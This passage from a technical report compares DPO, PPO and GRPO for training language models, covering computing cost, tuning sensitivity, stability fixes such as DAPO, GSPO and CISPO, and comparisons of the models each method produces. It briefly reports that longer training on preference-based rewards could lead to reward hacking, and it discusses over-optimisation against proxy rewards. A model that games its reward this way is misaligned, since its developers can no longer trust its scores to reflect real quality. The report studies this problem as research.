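Finding good settings takes labour and computing time. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β and three learning rates, which set the size of each update. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty and also varied the batch size, the number of answers per prompt, the number of updates per batch and the length of training. GRPO still has most of these settings, as well as the group size.

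DPO has few settings, but tuning them can take a lot of computing time. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used about 11,849 H100 GPU-hours to train and evaluate models with up to 14 billion parameters under many combinations of β and learning rate. At 4 billion parameters, the best combination would beat the worst in about 84% of comparisons, and the worst made the model perform worse than it had before DPO. The best settings for one model size or dataset often didn't suit another, so developers can't reliably copy them from a published recipe.

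Most developers need far fewer runs than a research project like this. Testing three values of β with three learning rates takes nine runs. At the 80 GPU-hours that Ai2 needed for its 8-billion-parameter model, the search would take 720 GPU-hours, more than Ai2's final PPO run at that size. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20% to 30% of a run helps predict which settings will do best. Stopping all nine runs after a quarter and finishing only the best one would take 240 GPU-hours. The developer also has to run proper evaluations, because the DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to the quality of the finished model.

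### The cost of comparisons

Choosing DPO doesn't by itself save anything on labels, and Ivison and colleagues used exactly the same labelled pairs for both methods.

The percentage DPO saves depends on the price of labels. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer buys 60,000 human comparisons at $1 each and rents GPUs at $3 an hour. A DPO run of 80 GPU-hours costs $240. If PPO takes 14 times as long, as in Ai2's comparison, it costs $3,360. Including labels, the totals are $60,240 for DPO and $63,360 for PPO, so DPO saves about 5%. If an AI judge makes the comparisons for 1 cent each, the totals fall to $840 and $3,960, and DPO saves almost 80%.

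Low training costs matter most to developers who already have cheap labels, as Hugging Face did with Zephyr. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe AI feedback as a response to the limits of human annotation. They add that AI feedback does not change the computing cost of a policy and critic, which DPO and GRPO address.

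PPO makes better use of comparisons than DPO in one respect. Once trained on them, a reward model can score any number of new answers, including answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. With DPO, a person or another judge must compare each new pair of answers.

Careful labelling can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Ivison and colleagues found that models trained on about 9,000 comparisons, with separate human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, performed as well overall as models trained on 159,000.

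GRPO with automatic checks needs no comparisons, but someone has to prepare tasks with answers that a program can check. For Tülu 3, Ai2 assembled about 30,000 prompts. Half came from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, which already had answers. The other half contained precise instructions, and Ai2 needed a function to check each type. Agent tasks take more work because each needs an environment in which the model can act. Lambert estimates that current frontier training uses about a million environments.

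### Larger budgets for reinforcement learning

Lambert shows how far reinforcement learning budgets have grown by comparing the GPU-hours that three models took for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
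| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | More than 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million (estimate) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times (estimate) |

Beam comes from the American company Reflection AI, and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines. The last ratio is the least certain, because Thinking Machines disclosed how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. GPU-hours exaggerate reinforcement learning's share of the total computation, because GPUs are less busy while they generate text. But a developer pays for a GPU whether or not it is busy, so GPU-hours are the better measure of cost.

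Beam's reinforcement learning took about 50 times as many GPU-hours as R1's, on much faster chips. Even if removing the critic saved the full 40% suggested by the count of operations, the saving would be small compared with this increase. The growth comes from the number of rollouts, or practice attempts. Reflection AI's run included more than 100 million. Sebastian Raschka notes that Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million for Inkling, an earlier model, and that reinforcement learning took most of the computing after pretraining.

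Cheaper rollouts probably encouraged some of this growth by making long runs affordable, but developers also expect the extra spending to pay off. Marshall (2026) explains in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection AI trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size. A developer pays for training once, and the shorter answers then reduce the cost of every task customers give the model.

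## Whether the methods are more stable and easier to tune

Developers also gave stability as a reason for choosing DPO and GRPO, but the word can mean the absence of any of three problems. Training can collapse, leaving a policy that writes gibberish or has lost abilities it had. A method can be so sensitive that a small change in a few settings ruins the result. Quality can also peak and then fall as training continues, which researchers call over-optimisation. A method that avoids one of these problems may still have a severe form of another.

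### PPO's trouble with λ

*DeepSeek-R1* compares PPO and GRPO on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, and plots their scores on the MATH benchmark. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0.

The setting λ determines how much an advantage relies on the critic's next few predictions instead of the reward at the end. GRPO doesn't have this setting, so the experiment supports DeepSeek's claim that GRPO is easier to tune. It is weaker evidence that PPO itself is worse, because changing λ alone removed most of the gap.

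*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) explains why 0.95 can work so badly. Developers took the value from research on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an attempt. In a mathematics problem, the only reward may arrive after thousands of tokens. When the ByteDance researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on hard problems with ordinary PPO, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. The automatic check did not depend on length, so they looked for the cause in the advantages and found two faults in the critic.

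The critic usually starts as a copy of a reward model, which is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic therefore predicts a low reward at the start of an answer and a higher one later, simply because the answer is more complete. PPO counts every rise in the prediction as an improvement, so early tokens get advantages that are too high. Training then favours early tokens over later ones, and answers get shorter.

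The other fault comes from λ, which PPO also uses to compute the critic's training targets. When λ is 0.95, the final reward loses 5% of its weight with each token back through the answer. About half the weight is left 14 tokens before the end, and only 0.6% at 100 tokens. Further back, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions for later tokens, which may be wrong. This is much less of a problem for short chat answers than for long chains of reasoning.

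Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a frozen policy, so that its predictions were reasonable before PPO began. They then used a λ of 1.0 for the critic's targets and a separate λ for the policy's advantages. The table shows accuracy on AIME competition problems with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

| Training | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
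| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| PPO with a critic trained in advance | 1.0 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO with a critic trained in advance | 1.0 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with a critic trained in advance | 1.0 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO with a critic trained in advance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |

A λ of 0.95 worked for the policy but hurt performance through the critic. PPO therefore seems to have done badly in DeepSeek's comparison mostly because this default is poor for long answers. Developers using PPO still have to choose how long to train the critic beforehand, which GRPO avoids because it has no critic. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 30.1% when the critic had trained for 100 steps beforehand, but 20.6% with 50 steps and 25.1% with 150.

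GRPO also has sensitive settings. DeepSeek warned that the clipping range ε "plays a crucial role", because a low value stops many tokens from contributing to the update and a high one can make training unstable. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which is 50 times the usual 0.2. A token with a positive advantage could become 11 times as likely before clipping stopped it from contributing, whereas a developer who used the usual value would have had a limit of 1.2 times.

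### DPO's settings

Ordinary DPO is less likely to collapse in the way Yuan and colleagues saw, because its training data are fixed and a bad update doesn't change the text in the next batch. In reinforcement learning, a policy that starts writing bad answers goes on to learn from them.

However, the quality of the result depends heavily on β, the learning rate and the data. The best value of β can depend on the learning rate, so Mahadik and colleagues tested the two together on five sizes of Qwen3. They compared the models on the Elo scale, which chess players use to express the odds of winning. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points, more than DPO's 176-point improvement on the starting model.

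Every size of model was tested with the same nine combinations of learning rate, from 0.000001 to 0.000004, and β, from 0.01 to 0.04. Even within this narrow range, combinations that worked well on the two smallest models tended to work badly on the three largest. The best combination overall at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion. This is awkward for developers, who often tune settings on a small model to save money.

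Changing the data could have the same effect. Mahadik and colleagues tested the nine combinations on Ai2's preference data from Olmo 3, then repeated the tests with UltraFeedback. At 0.6 billion parameters, the same combination performed best on both datasets. At 8 and 14 billion, the best combination on Ai2's data was the worst on UltraFeedback.

The best settings also depend on what the developer wants from the model. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.0000004 gave the best chat answers, but the best rate for fixed benchmarks, such as science and mathematics questions, was five times higher. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination of settings only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

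### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, quality can fall during long training because the reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using one reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model on the first model's labels, then optimised answers to score well on the second. Optimising too far could lower the answers' scores from the first model, and the size of this effect changed smoothly with the second model's parameter count.

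DPO can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and let them drift different distances from the reference model. All three methods showed over-optimisation, often before training had gone through the data once. This is probably because the implicit reward is also a proxy. DPO fits it to a limited set of answers, and it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger models.

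GRPO has the same weakness when it uses a reward model. The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. With all three algorithms, developers still need to save intermediate versions of the model and stop training at the right time.

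Meta, which had praised DPO's stability, changed the loss in two ways to make Llama 3's training more stable. One change was to leave formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, out of the loss. These tokens appear in both answers of a pair, so the original loss pushes the model to make them more and less likely at once. Meta suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

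The other change added 0.2 times the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. This preserves the format of the answers and keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling, which can happen with DPO alone. Both changes are easy to program, but Meta published no figures on how much either helped.

### Length and difficulty bias in GRPO

GRPO's formula divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in the answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalises long wrong answers too lightly compared with short ones. In the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. That works out to −0.0029 per token for a 200-token answer, but only −0.00029 per token for a 2,000-token answer. Among correct answers, training encourages short ones more strongly than long ones.

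R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and some of that growth may have come from the GRPO formula. Many readers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

Liu and colleagues also criticised the difficulty bias, the extra weight that dividing by the standard deviation gives to very easy and very hard prompts. This bias seems to be small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 prompts that used a single number to represent the language model's chance of success on each prompt. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17.0% of the learning signal with the division and 14.3% without it. The extra weight also helped the simulated policy master the hardest quarter of the prompts.

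Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. They tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B with questions from the MATH dataset. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. The researchers showed these results only as curves, and the model was small.

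The length bias existed before GRPO, in some of the open-source code for PPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source versions of PPO they examined, including the one in TRL, although PPO's own formula does not divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

### Loss of variety and wasted groups

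In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with ordinary GRPO and found that the answers within some groups became nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse, because entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different tokens. A policy that always writes the same solution can't discover a better one. Yu and colleagues saw the same collapse with PPO and traced it to the clipping that both algorithms use.

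Clipping usually limits the change in a token's probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because a 20% rise would take it to 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common choices can therefore become near certain, while rare ones gain very little from each batch. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% but kept the lower one at 20%, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens to zero. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used the same change in long training runs and also found that it preserved variety.

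The policy learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so fewer prompts contribute to each update and the updates become noisier. Yu and colleagues address this with dynamic sampling, which discards uninformative groups and generates more until the batch is full. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that this takes more computation. In Yu and colleagues' runs, however, the policy needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy, and total training time didn't change much.

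Yu and colleagues also average the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each answer first, so repetitive text gets the same penalty per token in a long answer as in a short one. Answers cut off at the length limit had counted as wrong even if their reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues first left these answers out of the loss, then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and increases linearly to −1 at 20,480.

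The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 as they added each change to the ones above it.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| Leave out answers that were cut off | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41% |
| Average the loss over tokens | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong (the full DAPO method) | 50% |

The total gain is large, but the gain from each change is harder to interpret. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, although the researchers averaged 32 attempts at each one. The order in which they added the changes also matters, because a change that adds one point late in the list might have added more on its own. The evidence is strongest for dynamic sampling and better handling of cut-off answers.

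### Collapse in long runs

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a more serious failure in which GRPO runs on large mixture-of-experts models could collapse permanently. Going back to an earlier saved version of the model and changing the clipping range, the length limit or the prompts did not fix the problem.

"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" attributes GRPO's instability to the ratio ρ, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Such a ratio can correct for data from an older policy when averaged over many samples, but GRPO applies it to a single sample of each token, which adds noise that accumulates over long answers. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models because an update can change which experts process a token. After one update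 to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts used for the same answer were different, so the ratios could change sharply.

The team had first dealt with this by recording which experts the model used when it wrote an answer and forcing it to use them again during training. This made GRPO work, but it took extra memory and communication between machines. Their later method, GSPO, replaces the separate ratios with one for the whole answer:

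s = ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/|y|)

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the answer, |y| is the number of tokens, and s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in an answer of 2,000 doubles in probability and the others stay the same, its ratio is 2, but s is about 1.00035. GSPO clips whole answers instead of tokens, and Zheng and colleagues set the upper limit on s at 1.0004, compared with 1.27 for the token ratios in GRPO.

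In their test, GSPO trained steadily without the recorded experts and scored higher than GRPO for the same amount of computation, even though GRPO used them. It did so while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. The researchers published curves but no table of results. Qwen also credits GSPO with improvements in its later Qwen3 models, which suggests the team trusted it in production.

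PPO's formula contains the same token ratios, so removing the critic didn't cause this failure. Collapse isn't inevitable with GRPO either, since DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, a far larger mixture-of-experts model, for 10,400 steps. The ratios matter only when a developer makes several updates from one batch, and Zheng and colleagues made four. With one update, GSPO and GRPO push the policy in the same direction.

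The Chinese company MiniMax instead changed what happens to a token that passes the clipping limit. In PPO and GRPO, such a token stops contributing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, explains that this most affects rare but important tokens, such as a "Wait" that leads the model to correct its own reasoning. CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), limits the token's weight but keeps it in the update.

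Suppose several updates have raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.03, so ρ is 3, and its advantage is +1.73. GRPO stops pushing the probability up. If CISPO's limit is 1.3 (an invented figure), it treats ρ as 1.3 and keeps pushing the probability up, with a weight of 1.3 × 1.73, or about 2.25. In MiniMax's test on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps. MiniMax still used a version of CISPO to train a later family of models, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

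MiniMax's own run with CISPO still had problems. As the developers raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the later parts of answers became garbled. Wrong answers had grown longer faster than correct ones, so these later parts received mostly negative updates. MiniMax blamed the combination of GRPO's advantage normalisation with averaging over tokens, which DAPO had used to prevent long, repetitive answers. The developers went back to a mixture of averaging per answer and per token, and tightened the limits on updates. They also stopped generation whenever 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

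Other failures came from numerical precision and optimiser settings rather than the formula. The same token got noticeably different probabilities during generation and training, and the reward stopped rising until MiniMax increased the numerical precision of the model's last layer. The Adam algorithm's default settings were also unsuitable. Adam adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and its default value was about a million times larger than most of the gradients in this run.

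### What remains of the simplicity claim

GRPO is still simpler than PPO after these repairs, because PPO has most of the same faults. PPO's formula uses the same token ratios and clipping limits, and its popular versions have the same length bias. A developer using PPO for long reasoning may need many of the same repairs and also has to prepare a critic. Only the wasted groups and the difficulty bias come from the way GRPO replaces the critic, and removing one division fixes the difficulty bias.

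Some of the repairs shorten the formula. Dr. GRPO removes two terms, and DAPO and CISPO drop the KL penalty. Lambert describes CISPO as a return to the style of REINFORCE. The difficult decisions are now mostly around the formula, such as which groups to discard and what to do with unfinished answers. Developers are also still revising the clipping. The survey that explains CISPO also describes a newer method, SAPO, which gradually reduces a token's influence instead of cutting it off at a fixed limit.

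For small models and short answers, much of this may be unnecessary. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with one answer per prompt and the raw reward of 0 or 1, without subtracting a baseline. Accuracy on GSM8K's test questions rose by 44 to 60 percentage points. The models started near zero, so part of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. Gains on MATH ranged from 0 to 18 points. Replacing the raw reward with GRPO's group advantage added a further 0 to 10 points, depending on the model and dataset.

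That result appears to conflict with Carrino and colleagues' finding that raw rewards without a baseline made a small model worse. However, the two teams used different models, data and settings, and Xie and colleagues kept the clipping. Neither experiment involved the long answers and large models for which developers designed most of the repairs.

At larger scale, knowing the algorithm isn't enough to reproduce a result. Yu and colleagues got 30% on AIME 2024 with ordinary GRPO, while DeepSeek had reported 47% after reinforcement learning on the same base model. Other teams also had trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results, and Yu and colleagues suspected that the first R1 report had left out critical training details.

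## Whether the cheaper methods train equally good models

Results are hard to reproduce across teams, so the most useful comparisons come from researchers who trained with both methods, using the same starting model and data. In the largest of these studies, well-tuned PPO usually did somewhat better than DPO. GRPO did as well as PPO when each update used enough answers, but worse when it used too few.

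### DPO and PPO on the same data

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO models led many academic benchmarks at the time while the best-known commercial assistants reportedly used PPO. They trained open models with both methods on safety, general dialogue and programming.

The safety test used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels each answer separately for helpfulness and safety. The researchers preferred the more helpful answer in a pair if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on general instructions. The researchers scored the results with models published with the dataset. A helpfulness score of zero matches Beaver, an earlier model from the dataset's creators.

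| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Ordinary DPO did badly here, in large part because of the data. The starting model wrote answers unlike those in the dataset, and fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised the safety rate by 16 points. Removing pairs of two unsafe answers helped further, probably because DPO otherwise learns to favour one unsafe answer over another. Removing pairs of two safe answers made the model safer but much less helpful, which is unsurprising because those were the only pairs in which the preference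 depended on helpfulness.

In this experiment, iterative DPO produced a model as safe as PPO's, so the DPO loss can produce a very safe model. However, the model was much less helpful than PPO's.

The gap was smaller in general dialogue. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than DPO's in 42% of comparisons and worse in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO led iterative DPO by 36% to 28%.

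The gap between PPO and DPO was largest in programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and could submit ten of those that passed the public tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the problems after fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. It solved only 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, when it produced many meaningless fragments of code.

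This probably exaggerates DPO's weakness. Ordinary DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model had not written. In a related test on APPS, another set of programming problems, the researchers used the model's own programs, but substituted a solution from the dataset when none of its five attempts was correct. Lanchantin and colleagues later improved a model's mathematics with DPO by pairing its own right and wrong answers.

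Xu and colleagues also showed that PPO can easily perform worse in such a comparison. The table gives the share of introductory APPS problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 18.0% |
| With advantages normalised across the batch | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
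| With a reference model that slowly follows the policy as well | 44.4% |

A team that stopped at the first PPO setup would have concluded that DPO was far better. Tuning differences like these may explain why some published comparisons, such as Ai2's for Tülu 3, favour DPO.

Ivison and colleagues compared the methods on a wider range of skills. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks, and the safety scores come from two of them.

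| Preference data | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

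PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain the lead in reasoning.

The paper also reports that PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO in safety, but almost all of this lead comes from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Both methods made the model less safe on that dataset, DPO more so. Without that dataset, PPO would have averaged 0.2 points lower than DPO.

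In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, the choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. When they trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, the best and worst average scores were 9.5 points apart. Training with DPO on UltraFeedback also gave better results than training with PPO on any of the other four datasets in the table. A developer with a limited budget would therefore gain more from finding better preference data than from switching to PPO.

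A better reward model can improve PPO slightly. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because the score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%. When training started from Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO with the large reward model averaged 65.8. (The paper's results table shows PPO ahead in this test, although a sentence in the text describes DPO as better.) When the researchers changed the PPO prompts to include more mathematics and code, the average fell to 58.9, well below DPO's.

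### The value of fresh answers

Comparing DPO with iterative DPO gives a rough idea of how much PPO gains from training on fresh answers. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue test, DPO scored an average of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, as measured by a separate reward model. Iterative DPO therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. Fresh answers may not explain all of that improvement, because iterative DPO also used a reward model's labels instead of human ones.

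*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for online training over offline training. Neither a lack of variety in the fixed dataset used for offline training nor the poor quality of its answers was enough by itself to explain the gap.

In the same experiments, policies trained offline were better than those trained online at picking the better of two answers, but worse at generating answers. This may be why the DPO loss is a poor guide to the quality of the finished model.

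The DeepMind experiments used IPO, a close relative of DPO, so they don't show how the original DPO loss behaves. Lanchantin and colleagues used the original loss and also got better results with fresh answers. Together with Xu and colleagues' results, this suggests that DPO produces worse models mainly when developers train on old answers. Generating new ones recovers much of the lost quality but gives up some of DPO's savings.

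### GRPO and PPO at different batch sizes

GRPO and PPO both train on answers newly generated by the model, so the main difference to compare is the critic, which PPO uses and GRPO doesn't. In DeepSeek's own test, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO when λ, a setting in PPO's advantage estimate, was 1. More recent papers on methods with a critic report better results than GRPO's, but usually at only one batch size.

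Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), from Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University, suspected in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that which method performs better might depend on the number of answers in each update. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The others trained small networks to control a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah.

GRPO and PPO used the same update formula, starting model and number of answers per update, and differed only in how they calculated the advantages. GRPO compared up to 16 answers to each prompt, while PPO used one answer per prompt and a critic as large as the policy.

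To avoid the problems that a fixed λ causes in long answers, the researchers adjusted it to the length of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αH)

where H is the number of tokens and α is a setting. With a small α, PPO relies heavily on the critic's predictions. At the first token of a long answer, the actual reward has a weight of only 0.0045% when α is 0.1, but 14% when α is 0.5 and 51% when α is 1.5.

The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems and tested it on five benchmarks. The terminal runs trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete computing tasks by typing commands, with up to 64 turns and about 65,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows the average test scores.

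| Task and answers per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
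| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO was better with small batches, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. PPO's largest lead was 5.9 points, on terminal tasks with 512 answers per update. At 2,048 answers, the three methods were within 0.6 points of each other. In mathematics, the version of PPO that relied most on its critic fell behind GRPO at the two largest batch sizes, but the other two versions kept up.

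DeepSeekMath used batches of 1,024 answers, about the size at which GRPO stopped performing worse than PPO in these mathematics runs. DeepSeek may therefore have lost little or no performance by dropping the critic, although its model and reward differed from those in the runs.

The mathematics results are more reliable than the terminal results. The researchers ran each mathematics setting with three random seeds but each terminal setting only once, so the 5.9 points may partly be luck. The critics also received information that the policy did not, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or the tests that graded a terminal task. In mathematics, withholding this information from the critic changed the average score by no more than 0.3 points, but the researchers didn't repeat this check on the terminal tasks.

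### Noise and bias

Ideally, an update moves the policy in the direction that most increases expected reward. Both methods only estimate this direction. Larger batches reduce the noise in the estimate, but not the bias from errors in the critic's predictions.

Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off with an approximate formula for how closely an update follows the ideal direction:

closeness ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

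Closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. B is the number of answers in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the closeness the method would reach with an unlimited batch. For GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, c is 1. PPO's critic usually lowers the noise, but errors in its predictions can lower c.

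As an invented example, suppose PPO has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 500, while GRPO has a c of 1 and a ν of 4,000. With 100 answers, PPO's closeness is about 0.33 and GRPO's about 0.16. With 10,000 answers, PPO reaches 0.78 and GRPO 0.85. The two are equal at about 5,700 answers.

Relying less on the critic brings PPO's c closer to 1, which explains why PPO versions with a larger α still matched GRPO at large batch sizes. In the control tasks, PPO with λ at exactly 1 did almost as well as the version with α at 1.5. This supports the earlier suspicion that the critic mainly provides a baseline at such settings.

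Longer tasks make the noise worse, because one reward at the end has to guide more decisions. In HalfCheetah, GRPO's ν rose from 144 for attempts of five actions to 4,032 for attempts of 200. In the pendulum task, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake PPO with α = 0.1 on the shortest attempts, 256 on medium ones and 65,536 on the longest. On the longest HalfCheetah attempts, GRPO never caught up with the two versions of PPO that relied less on the critic, even with 65,536 attempts per update.

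The researchers directly measured the noise and bias only in the control tasks, where the formula predicted both well. The language model results follow the same pattern, but they don't prove that length caused the difference, because mathematics and terminal tasks differ in many ways besides length.

### The computing cost of equal quality

When each attempt takes a lot of compute, a critic can save more compute than it uses by making each attempt more useful. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update scored 33.8, and GRPO with 512 scored 32.9. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO run took 91 GPU-hours and the GRPO run 342. Their estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for training the critic in advance, which was done once for several PPO runs. Adding all of that time to a single PPO run gives 141 GPU-hours, less than half of GRPO's total.

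With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO had the advantage instead, matching both versions of PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. The batch was large enough to average out most of the noise, so the critic added computation without improving the result.

The best choice therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can afford to collect for each update. Mathematics answers are cheap enough to generate by the thousand, but attempts at long software tasks cost far more. Generating the attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal runs, and the estimates above leave out the cost of running a simulated computer for each attempt.

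These results may not hold at the scale of the largest developers, because both language models were small and each terminal run lasted only 200 updates. The researchers also didn't test smaller critics, which could make PPO cheaper.

### Why Zhipu returned to a critic

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, went back to using a critic in training for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was built for long tasks such as deep research and debugging, and can handle up to a million tokens of text at once, compared with 200,000 for GLM-5.

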